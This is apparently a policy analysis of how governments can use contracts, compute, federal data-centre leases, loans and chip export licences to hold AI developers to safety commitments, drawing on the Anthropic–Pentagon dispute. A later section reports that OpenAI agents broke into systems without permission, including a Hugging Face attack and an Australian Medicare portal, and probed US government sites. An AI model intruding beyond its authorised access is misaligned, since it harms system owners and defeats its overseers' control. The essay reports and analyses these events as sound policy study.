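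Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its contracts, while other agencies can still buy from the company. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably hear the case, noting that it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

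### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's post. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that it was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

The agreement accepted "any lawful use" as the general rule. On surveillance and autonomous weapons, it referred to existing laws and Pentagon policies, which OpenAI said the contract fixed "as they exist today". OpenAI did not publish the full text, so outsiders could not check how the contract would apply if a law or policy changed.

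Many of OpenAI's users and employees objected. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. On 2 March Altman announced amendments, one of which barred the military from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had agreed not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, use the service without a new agreement.

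On paper, OpenAI had obtained something close to one of the two restrictions for which the government was punishing Anthropic. Tillipman thinks the main difference is who interprets the limit. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce. OpenAI's limits depend on laws and policies that the government interprets first, and a contractor that disagrees usually has to dispute that interpretation months or years later.

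The word "intentionally" also leaves room for dispute. If an analyst asked a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the result included detailed profiles of fifty Americans, the Pentagon could say that it had not intentionally watched any of them. Under a flat ban on mass surveillance, the dispute would be about what the system did, regardless of what the analyst intended.

OpenAI relied more on technical controls. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, monitor their use with its own software and keep security-cleared staff involved. These controls could stop a prohibited use as it happened, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. But they conflict with the January memo's preference for models without such constraints, and it is unclear whether the controls or the memo would prevail if OpenAI's software blocked a lawful request. Altman told employees that he hoped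 the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the military whatever it wanted.

### Why the threat did not change Anthropic's position

Anthropic kept its two restrictions throughout, even though its own executives estimated that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars. The simplest explanation is that it valued the restrictions more. It told the court that giving them up would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created the company. Giving in might also have driven away employees and customers who had chosen Anthropic for its stance on safety. Together, these potential losses made c, what Anthropic would lose by giving in, large.

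Anthropic may also have doubted that the Pentagon would carry out its threat. The military was using Claude in a war, Michael was still sending friendly drafts, and Hegseth had said in the same meeting that he might force the company to keep supplying the model. All of this would have lowered Anthropic's estimate of q, the chance of being cut off if it refused.

Accepting the terms may not have protected the company either. In a later filing, government lawyers wrote that the department was worried about Anthropic secretly altering its models, whatever rights the contract gave the department. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the terms on 27 February. If she was right, the chance of losing the business despite complying (r) was high, so the company had little to gain by giving in. But Hegseth's ultimatum did offer a way to avoid punishment,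 and the D.C. Circuit majority thought that the refusal had caused the exclusion. The lawyers may only have been looking for the justification most likely to survive in court.

The threat may have had more effect on other developers, but that effect is difficult to measure. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably to warn other AI companies and defence contractors. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" on the same day, but it had been negotiating before the government carried out the threat. It could have been responding to Hegseth's ultimatum, or simply to the chance to win a rival's business. OpenAI's amendments after the exclusion added limits on the Pentagon.

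Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. A group of 38 employees at leading AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the risks of AI. All of them supported Anthropic's case, and none named a company that had dropped a restriction in response. In June, the White House memorandum NSPM-11 extended a similar threat to all national security suppliers, so later concessions may result as much from the memorandum as from Anthropic's example.

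### Would a threat in favour of safety be believed?

The case weakens the argument that governments depend too heavily on frontier developers to cut any of them off. During a war, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the first frontier developer on its classified networks. It limited the disruption by spreading the change over several months and signing an agreement with a competitor on the day of the exclusion. An agency could use the same methods whatever its reason for leaving a developer, including that the developer skipped its safety tests.

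The D.C. Circuit's ruling could also help the government hold developers to safety commitments. If a supplier can be a supply chain risk without bad intent, the same statute might cover a developer that failed to protect its models from theft or tampering. Such a developer would arguably fit a law about sabotage and manipulation better than Anthropic did. The ruling would be less useful against a company that broke a promise to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that failure would not disrupt the Pentagon's systems.

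The main reason for doubt is that the Pentagon was trying to get more use out of Claude. Suppose it valued Claude with the two restrictions at 80, expected a replacement to be worth 65 after switching costs, and valued warning other suppliers at 20. Leaving was then worth 85, so the threat was credible. Now suppose Anthropic had dropped the restrictions but released a model before finishing its safety tests. The Pentagon might value that model at 95, since it would do everything the military asked. The replacement would still be worth 65, but a warning might be worth only 5, because better testing by other developers would mostly benefit people outside the department. Leaving would then be worth 70, so the Pentagon would stay.

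These numbers are invented, but they seem plausible given the January memo, in which Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (a model not behaving as its makers intended). An official who agreed with him would be reluctant to give up a capable model over an unfinished test.

Finding a replacement could also be difficult. OpenAI was a useful alternative because it accepted the term that Anthropic had refused. If the Pentagon dropped a developer for breaking a safety commitment, it would first have to verify that the replacement had kept its own. When developers are racing to release similar models, several may have skipped the same precautions.

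The government's hostility to Anthropic also makes the case a poor guide to how it would treat other companies. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and he and Hegseth both attacked its politics as well as its contract terms. A developer on better terms with the administration might expect more patience after a missed test. It might also conclude from Anthropic's experience that it is more likely to lose government business by insisting on limits than by breaking its safety promises.

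## Chips, sites, power and public computers as leverage

Anthropic could do without the Pentagon's money, but every frontier developer needs compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why a government can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs are hard to hide because they take thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can keep other people from using them, whereas anyone who obtains an algorithm can copy it. Officials can count chips and measure their computing power. Only a few companies design and make the most advanced chips.

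These features help a government find out who can train a frontier model, but they are much less useful for checking whether a developer has kept a safety commitment. An inspector could confirm that 50,000 chips are running at a site without learning whether the developer finished testing its model for biological weapons risks. The chip makers are also private companies, so a government has leverage only if it supplies something itself or the developer needs its permission.

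Later research has looked at how long compute will remain a useful point of control. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one would take about 11,000 in two years at the slow end of that range, and fewer than 30 at the fast end. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes ways to improve a model with little extra training compute, such as letting it work for longer on each answer, or fine-tuning it, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute.

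Falling compute needs matter most for efforts to stop dangerous models from spreading widely. They matter less for bargaining with frontier developers, because those developers keep buying more compute to beat their rivals' newest models. But losing one data centre would be more likely to delay a developer with other sources of compute than to stop it. The developer could still improve and sell its existing models. It could probably also keep finding better algorithms, since *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight limits on compute would dramatically slow that work.

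### Public computers

Time on a government-owned computer is the easiest form of compute to take back. The operator can close the developer's account and give the time to another applicant, so the government loses very little. The threat to withdraw access is therefore credible, but frontier developers have little reason to fear it because they hardly use these machines.

The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. It gives researchers time on public supercomputers and access to resources donated by companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million of support and Microsoft $20 million of cloud credits, so the programme depends partly on the AI industry. Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost about £225 million and opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Its users are mainly researchers and smaller companies.

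In 2025 India's government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national language model and allotted it 4,096 Nvidia chips for six months. Such a small company would have had trouble replacing them. The government could have granted access one month at a time, as Sarvam completed agreed safety tests. But it also wanted the model, and cutting off access halfway would have left its own project unfinished.

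A frontier developer can buy far more computing power than a public supercomputer provides. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal, worth tens of billions of dollars, for up to a million of Google's AI chips. It expected the deal to provide more than a gigawatt of computing capacity in 2026. El Capitan, a US government machine that ranked as the world's fastest supercomputer in 2025, cost about $600 million and draws about 30 megawatts. Power is only a rough measure of computing, but by that measure Anthropic's deal equals more than thirty El Capitans.

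Governments are building larger computers, often with the same companies' help. In October 2025 the US Energy Department announced Solstice, a computer with 100,000 Nvidia chips that it plans to build with Nvidia and Oracle. Time on a computer that size might interest a frontier developer, but a company that already has a gigawatt of its own computing capacity would be unlikely to delay a release to keep that access.

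### Executive Order 14141

The US government can also bargain with land. Some federal sites, such as former uranium plants, already have water and power lines, and the agency that owns them can help speed up permits. On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden used Executive Order 14141 to direct the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites where companies could build frontier AI data centres. The companies would own the buildings and pay all the costs, including market rent for the land.

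The order also told the departments what to require in the leases, as far as the law and national security allowed. The main terms appear in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025).

| Subject | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|
| Security | Follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
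| Model evaluation | Sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to help it study the risks of models developed, run or stored at the site |
| Investors | Report who was financing the site and its models, and limit the role of anyone the departments considered a security risk |
| Government use | Commit to offering models for national security work at market rates or better |
| Electricity | Obtain enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour |
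| Spare capacity | Plan to offer computing power not needed for frontier training to start-ups and small firms |

The departments were also to consider each bidder's security plans when choosing the winners, which was when they could most easily turn a company away. The evaluation term covered models stored or run at the site, so a developer could not avoid it by training a model elsewhere and moving it there.

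The order had large gaps as a way to enforce safety commitments. It specified no consequences for a model that did badly in an evaluation, and did not require developers to delay a release or keep their own promises about testing. It called for penalties only in separate rules on protecting computing hardware. The data centre's owner or operator had to make the evaluation agreement, and that might not be the company training models there. A developer that rented space would be bound only if its landlord passed the term on, as with subcontractors in procurement.

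Order 14141 lasted about six months. On his first day in office, President Trump revoked Biden's earlier Order 14110, which was to supply some of the security guidelines for the leases. On 23 July he revoked Order 14141, ending its security and evaluation terms along with its clean power rules (CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records both revocations). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) said the order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements".

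Trump's replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), keeps the offer of land and adds faster permits and possible loans, grants and tax incentives. It has no provision for developers to have their models evaluated.

Developers apparently never had to accept the Biden terms. The Energy Department invited applications for land at Idaho National Laboratory on 8 September 2025, according to Mondaq's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (2025), and for land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, three weeks later. The case therefore does not show whether a developer would have complied, or whether the government would have enforced the terms against one that did not.

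The revocation is good evidence that conditions set by one president may not last. If a company had signed a lease in the spring of 2025, its duties would have survived the revocation because they were in a contract. But a new administration could have ignored breaches or agreed to delete the terms. A contract protects a company from new government demands better than it preserves safety conditions the government no longer wants.

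A data centre can outlast several administrations, so a developer that dislikes a testing condition can sign the lease, comply as little as possible and hope a later president drops it. If Congress wrote the condition into law, a president could not repeal it alone but could still stop enforcing it, as Nixon did with the threat to cut off funding to segregated schools.

### Taking back a site

A government that leases out a site keeps more control than one that sells it. The lessor may keep ownership, regulatory powers and the right to inspect, according to *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026).

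The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) shows how strong a government's position can be as a landlord. At Oak Ridge, the department can end a lease under conditions that the lease will define. When a lease ends, the tenant must clear the site and restore the land at its own expense, though the department can choose to keep some of the buildings without paying for them.

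The most detailed condition concerns foreign influence. The department reviews each project for this risk throughout the lease, and companies must update their disclosures within 15 business days of learning of a relevant change, such as new foreign ownership. If the department finds a serious risk that the company cannot sufficiently reduce, it can end the lease, and the company cannot appeal. A department could enforce safety commitments in the same way. Developers would have to report a missed test within 15 days and would get a chance to complete it before the department considered ending the lease.

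Carrying out that threat could also hurt the government. One aim of the Oak Ridge project is to find ways to support the national laboratory's own computing needs from as early as October 2028. In Idaho, applicants could offer to provide computing resources. If a laboratory comes to rely on its tenant's data centre, the government would lose a service it uses, like a buyer that drops its supplier.

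The government may also have to pay to get its land back. Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk* reports that the Interior Department paid four groups of wind developers about $2.7 billion in 2026 to give up nine lease areas. Seven states sued, arguing that the payments were illegal, and the case was undecided when the article appeared. Offshore leasing law has a formula for compensating companies whose leases the government cancels, but no such formula exists for Energy Department data centre leases, so neither side can be sure how much a cancellation would cost.

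The buyouts are also a warning about assurance. The wind developers lost their projects because the administration disliked their industry, not because of any condition on their conduct. If AI developers expect a future president to dislike data centres, they may think they could lose a site even if they finish every test.

### The obsolescing bargain

A company has most of the bargaining power before it builds a factory or a mine, because it can still go elsewhere. Once it has built one, the host government can ask for more. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) calls it the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments.

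Suppose a copper mine costs 100 to build and 10 a year to run, and earns 30 a year. The host government offers low taxes to attract the company, then raises the tax to 15 a year once the mine is open. The company keeps the mine open because it still makes 5 a year, and would make nothing by closing. At that rate it would take twenty years to recover its investment, and it probably would not have built the mine if it had foreseen the tax.

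The same reasoning suggests that a government could attract a developer with land and power, then add a testing requirement once the data centre was running. This would work only if the government still controlled something the data centre needed, as a landlord does.

The historical evidence for Vernon's theory is mixed. Nationalisation of foreign companies' operations rose until the mid-1970s. But Andersson found that practically all countries then gave up the policy within about five years, even though the theory implies that they should have become better able to take over and run foreign businesses. A likely reason is that they wanted more investment, and seizing one company's mine could deter other companies. Governments could still make smaller demands, such as higher taxes.

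The US government also wants more investment. By April 2025 the Energy Department had identified 16 sites for AI data centres. In July 2026 it chose a company to develop a data centre at Savannah River in South Carolina, but the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that runs the site, said this only began negotiations over a lease (NNSA, 2026). If the government imposed new conditions on the first data centre to be finished, companies still negotiating might ask for stronger protection against such changes or build on private land instead.

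Data centres differ from mines because much of their value is in equipment that ages quickly. The investment firm Brookfield plans a $100 billion complex at a former uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky. According to KIRO 7's *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant*, Brookfield expects to spend 30 per cent on construction and power, and the rest on equipment such as servers and chips. Chips may be worth replacing after about five years. If the $70 billion of equipment lost its value evenly over that time, it would be worth $14 billion after four years.

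The owner would then have to decide whether to spend tens of billions more at the same site, and the government would again have to persuade it to invest. The government's bargaining power would be greatest soon after new chips arrived and weaken as they aged. In Vernon's model the company makes one large investment, but a data centre owner makes a new one every few years.

Chips can also be moved, but only to a place with enough electricity. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* (2026) compared candidate sites and found that almost none had enough existing generating capacity for a gigawatt-scale data centre. At that scale, energy infrastructure can cost about as much as the data centre itself. A company with a working site would therefore be reluctant to leave it, which strengthens the landlord's bargaining position even when the chips are old.

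Local employment fits Vernon's pattern. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) predicts about 8,000 construction jobs at Paducah but only 600 permanent ones. Closing the site would therefore eliminate far fewer jobs after construction than during it. But by then the area might depend on the project's tax payments, and the regional grid might depend on its surplus electricity. Local officials and members of Congress would have good reason to oppose closing the site over a missed safety test, because most of the benefits of closing it would go to people elsewhere.

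If a government ends a data centre's site lease over a broken safety commitment, the company that loses the site may not be the one that broke the commitment. At the former Portsmouth uranium plant in Piketon, Ohio, SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, holds the lease for a planned 10-gigawatt data centre. OpenAI was expected to rent all of it for a reported 20 years but, according to Latitude Media, had not yet signed. If the government ended the lease because OpenAI skipped a test, SB Energy would lose the site and OpenAI would lose computing capacity. SB Energy might press OpenAI to comply, especially if their rental contract made OpenAI liable for the loss. It might also lobby the government to overlook the breach.

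### Permits, power and loans

Developers value fast permits because each month of delay is a month without the computing power. The Portsmouth project has a federal status that puts all the permitting agencies on a common timetable, when they might otherwise work one after another. Once the agencies have issued the permits, however, the developer has already gained the time. The agencies could revoke an environmental permit if a company broke its terms, but those terms cover things like air and water pollution, so a missed AI test would not normally be a breach.

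The federal government often does not control the electricity supply either. At Oak Ridge, the tenant must arrange its own connection with the utility, and at Paducah, Kentucky's regulators must approve the power agreement. A federal agency could not simply switch off the power to enforce a safety commitment, and a state regulator concerned mainly with electricity bills may not want to.

A phased project gives the government a better opportunity. The first phase of the Portsmouth project is to use 800 megawatts, 8 per cent of the planned total, and was not expected to open until 2028. The government could approve each new phase only if the developers using the site had kept their commitments. Refusing the next phase would leave the existing data centre running, so it would cost less than a closure and be a more credible threat. The threat would weaken as the project neared completion.

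Loans lose leverage in the same way. The Energy Department can lend up to 80 per cent of the eligible costs of energy projects, including power for data centres, for up to 30 years. Borrowers must meet conditions before they receive the money, and officials could add a safety condition. Suppose a project qualifies for an $8 billion loan. When half has been paid out, the government can still withhold $4 billion, but it could lose the $4 billion already lent if the project fails. Once it has lent the full $8 billion, it has nothing left to withhold, and closing the site could leave the borrower unable to repay the full amount.

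The government also cannot freely combine these forms of help to raise a developer's stake, because the law generally bars such loans for projects that receive certain other federal support. A project on federal land can still qualify if the tenant pays full market rent in cash, but it may not if the rent is lower. The restriction protects taxpayers from supporting a project twice, but it also limits how much support an agency can threaten to withdraw.

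### Chip export licences

An American company needs a licence to sell advanced chips to certain countries. The government can refuse future shipments much more easily than it can close a working data centre. It cannot easily recover chips that have already arrived, but the buyer will eventually need newer ones and so has a reason to keep to the licence's terms.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. A similar licence could require a data centre's customers to complete safety tests. It would affect American developers only if they used compute abroad, since chips sold and used within the United States need no export licence.

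Refusing a licence costs the chip maker sales and can strain relations with an ally. It can also cost the government money. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, which Nvidia had designed for China. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. A government that takes a share of the revenue has an extra reason to keep approving sales, even if a buyer breaks a condition.

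### Trading speed for security

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has argued that the government should help companies build large AI data centres faster if they accept strict security requirements. Order 14141 was an attempt at such a bargain. RAND more modestly recommends formal guidelines for public-private data centre projects, to settle who bears the risks and who is responsible for security.

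Security commitments are a promising thing for governments to ask for in return for their support, because developers already want to protect their model weights from theft. Extra guards and stronger computer defences cost money, but they do not have to delay a release. However, because developers already want this protection, a government may use its bargaining power on precautions they would have taken anyway. A developer that readily accepts security rules might still refuse to delay a model until its tests are finished, since the delay could cost much more in lost sales.

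The offer also has to be better than building without federal help, since most data centres stand on land that companies own or rent privately. Suppose a federal site would open six months earlier than a private one, and the developer values the extra time at $2 billion. The developer would accept security rules that cost $1 billion, but not rules that cost $3 billion. Conditions that slow the project down would add to the cost and also reduce the time saved.

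Residents may object to a bargain they had no say in. People near the Idaho site have raised concerns about the aquifer beneath it, and a new group in Kentucky has questioned the Paducah project. RAND ran an exercise with 14 participants from government and industry in which local opposition, lawsuits and infrastructure disputes at a federally approved site grew into overlapping legal, political and security crises. If the government shortens the review in return for a security promise, residents have less time to raise problems, and they may turn to the courts instead. A lawsuit could then cancel out the time the developer had hoped to save by accepting the security rules.

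## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into computers that their developers had no permission to enter. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then searched its records for similar behaviour and found that its agents had also entered or probed government websites. Governments could have responded by buying less from OpenAI.

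The aftermath of the 2026 incidents is the closest thing so far to a test of whether governments enforce safety through their purchases. The test is imperfect because no government is known to have had a contract that made payment depend on preventing the behaviour seen in these incidents. Officials had to decide whether to punish a supplier for a safety failure that may not have broken any contract.

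### Australia's Medicare portal

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of a public release. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

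OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September. Two weeks later the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public and said he had complained to Sam Altman about the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and decided to move the portal's data to a better-protected site. In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney and apologised to a parliamentary inquiry.

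The main result was a plan for a new law. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that Albanese announced a bill, due in 2027, that would make incident reporting mandatory and create a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The same government had dropped plans for mandatory AI guardrails less than a year earlier, according to Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?*. OpenAI seems likely to escape punishment. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

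No Australian agency appears to have suspended, renegotiated or withheld an OpenAI contract, though an agency could have delayed a purchase without announcing it. It is unclear how much the government was buying from OpenAI, so it may have had little to withhold.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the Australian government was keen for American AI companies to invest in research in Australia. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the breach "relatively minor" and said that Australia had to engage with frontier developers to influence the technology. Australia does not seem to have held back because it needed the most advanced models for its own defence. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* quotes official advice that agencies "do not need access to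 the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected".

OpenAI changed some of its practices without losing a contract. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for misbehaving agents. A year at that rate would cost about $180 million, close to the $200 million ceiling of its 2025 Pentagon agreement. Australia did little to prompt the search, which OpenAI had begun after the Hugging Face attack, but the figure shows that a developer may spend more repairing its reputation than a typical government contract is worth.

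### New deals for OpenAI

On 10 September, about a day after OpenAI emailed the Australian government, the General Services Administration (GSA) announced a new agreement for American agencies to use ChatGPT. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that the agreement replaced the $1 deal with a half-price rate until the end of 2028. The GSA signed it even though the Hugging Face attack was already public.

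Later that month the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer. The new prices were due to start on 1 October. It is not known whether any federal agency responded by suspending its use of ChatGPT or asking for different terms. ExecutiveGov's *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access* says agencies have no minimum order or spending commitment, so an agency could stop using the product without announcing it. OpenAI would lose some sales, but other developers might never hear about it, so the agency would gain little future compliance (D in the credibility test).

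The GSA had treated Anthropic very differently. It took Claude off its AI platform as soon as Trump ordered agencies to stop using it, and reversed the removal only after a court injunction, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal* (2026). The GSA had no such order about OpenAI. The difference suggests that the White House's wishes mattered more than how hard the supplier was to replace.

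California sued OpenAI and bought its products within a few weeks. In November the state's attorney general accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing models without safeguards. The same week, the University of California announced that it would pay OpenAI $1.2 million a year for ChatGPT and coding tools on all ten campuses (Los Angeles Times, *UC jumps into AI with systemwide OpenAI deal as faculty urge caution*, 2026). On 4 December the state offered its agencies a discounted version of ChatGPT (Constantin, *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*, 2026).

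The university had been negotiating since at least October, before the lawsuit, and the attorney general does not decide what the university or other agencies buy. Similarly, in the BP case, the Environmental Protection Agency could suspend the company, but only the military needed its fuel. The state can also sue without giving up any of its software. Cancelling the university's deal would have put almost no pressure on OpenAI, whose annualised revenue of about $70 billion amounts to $1.2 million roughly every nine minutes.

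### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The White House's broadest response to the incidents was a set of promises. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to have internal controls, including controls to stop its models from hacking other systems, and an internal team that checks whether the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator is to make its own assessment, and an independent board committee is to oversee all of this.

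Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the Accord is not legally binding, sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it.

On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists.

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
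| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for its internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The White House statement, as The Standard reported it, does not include any loss of business for companies that miss a deadline. An agency could still penalize a company for missing one, for instance by scoring it lower in the next contract competition. But an official would have to choose to do so, and the GSA's agreement with OpenAI is not known to depend on the Accord.

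The first deadline is fairly easy to check, because anyone can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company could meet it without achieving much, because the Accord does not specify what the auditor must test or who is qualified. It could, for example, hire a small consultancy on 30 December to review one narrow procedure. The companies are to develop the standards themselves, and a company that only aims to hold a board meeting has not clearly broken its word if the meeting slips to March.

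A company that missed a date could still face other consequences. The Accord acknowledges that its steps might one day become law, and a company that ignored them would strengthen the case for legislation. If California can show that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, a developer that announced an audit but never commissioned one could also face a similar lawsuit. Neither consequence would require an agency to stop using the developer's model.

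### Do governments want to enforce safety?

An agency that insists on safety may have to pay more. Suppose it pays $5 million a year under the GSA agreement for ChatGPT use that would cost $10 million at standard prices. If it drops OpenAI over a missed audit and the only suitable rival charges full price, its bill doubles. When the GSA signed the agreement, its discounts for Claude and Google's Gemini were about to expire, and it had not announced any renewals. Discounts therefore lower w, the value of stopping, unless several suppliers offer them.

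Some officials also argue against delay because the United States is in a race with China, which may catch up if American developers spend months on tests that Chinese developers skip. In its January memo, the Pentagon ranked slowness as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, which fits this reasoning. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, objects that the administration has never made clear what would count as winning, or whether the race is between countries or between American companies.

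That ambiguity matters for purchasing. If an agency moves its business from one American developer to another, China gains nothing directly. The argument is stronger against a condition that slows every American developer, or against excluding the only company with a particular capability. It also supports some safety conditions, because Chinese hackers could steal models from a developer that guards them badly, and the United States would then lose much of its lead.

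Developers also can't count on a government's concern or indifference about AI safety to last. Under President Biden, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 whether they would keep them. Its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that only some explicitly said yes, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, predicted that companies would face less federal pressure. Yet less than two years into his term, Trump had persuaded several of the same companies to promise outside audits. Australia reversed its position on mandatory rules even faster, without a change of government.

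Governments plausibly do want these conditions. The incidents made safety failures a problem for agencies as well as for people outside them. An agency whose website has been hacked may value the supplier's product less afterwards, which lowers v and makes leaving more attractive. Voters are worried too. The Straits Times cites an August survey in which 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity.

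A committee of Australian politicians, including members of both main parties, recommended requiring companies that train frontier models in Australia to give the country's signals intelligence agency early access to them, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. This condition would put little pressure on a developer that can train its models elsewhere.

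The Australian and Californian responses suggest that governments want AI developers to be safer but would rather pursue this through laws and courts than through their own purchases. That preference is sensible for a government that wants to keep using the product, but it is slower to take effect. Australia's bill is due more than six months after the breach, while an agency can often stop buying within days.

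### Detecting a breach

A government cannot punish a breach it does not know about, and US agencies often lack the contract rights needed to find one. Tillipman argues that the government does not secure adequate transparency and audit rights when it buys AI through commercial routes, a more serious failure that the public debate over Anthropic's restrictions missed. The GSA's new clause, in force since October, partly addresses this by letting the government test the models it buys and requiring contractors to report weakened guardrails.

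Those rights would not have uncovered the Medicare breach, because no customer had bought the model that caused it. The model was unreleased, and OpenAI was using it for internal work. Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs.

The government almost missed OpenAI's report, which the company sent to an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody noticed it for nearly 36 hours, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office knew. Marles had met Altman about a week before the email arrived, but the government still had not been formally told. A ministry that wants developers to report their failures therefore also needs staff to read the reports.

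Threatening to cut off developers can make them less willing to report incidents. Suppose a developer discovers an incident that outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of finding on their own, and that it would lose a contract worth 50 if the government learned of it. The developer would lose 50 by reporting but only 10 on average by staying silent, so it stays silent. If the government promises not to end the contract over incidents that developers report promptly, and the embarrassment of reporting is equivalent to a loss of only 5, the developer reports.

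Australia's parliamentary committee proposed a similar bargain. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that regulators could not base penalties on information that companies are required to report, but could still investigate independently and penalise companies based on their findings. The committee also wants evaluators to work inside AI developers with "employee-like access", which would make unreported problems more likely to be discovered and so make it riskier for developers to hide them. Because most frontier developers train their models abroad, Australia would have to rely partly on other countries' safety institutes to check them.

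*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to judge from public evidence whether the 16 companies that signed the Biden-era commitments had kept them. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave, and gave one point for each question that the company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, answered satisfactorily.

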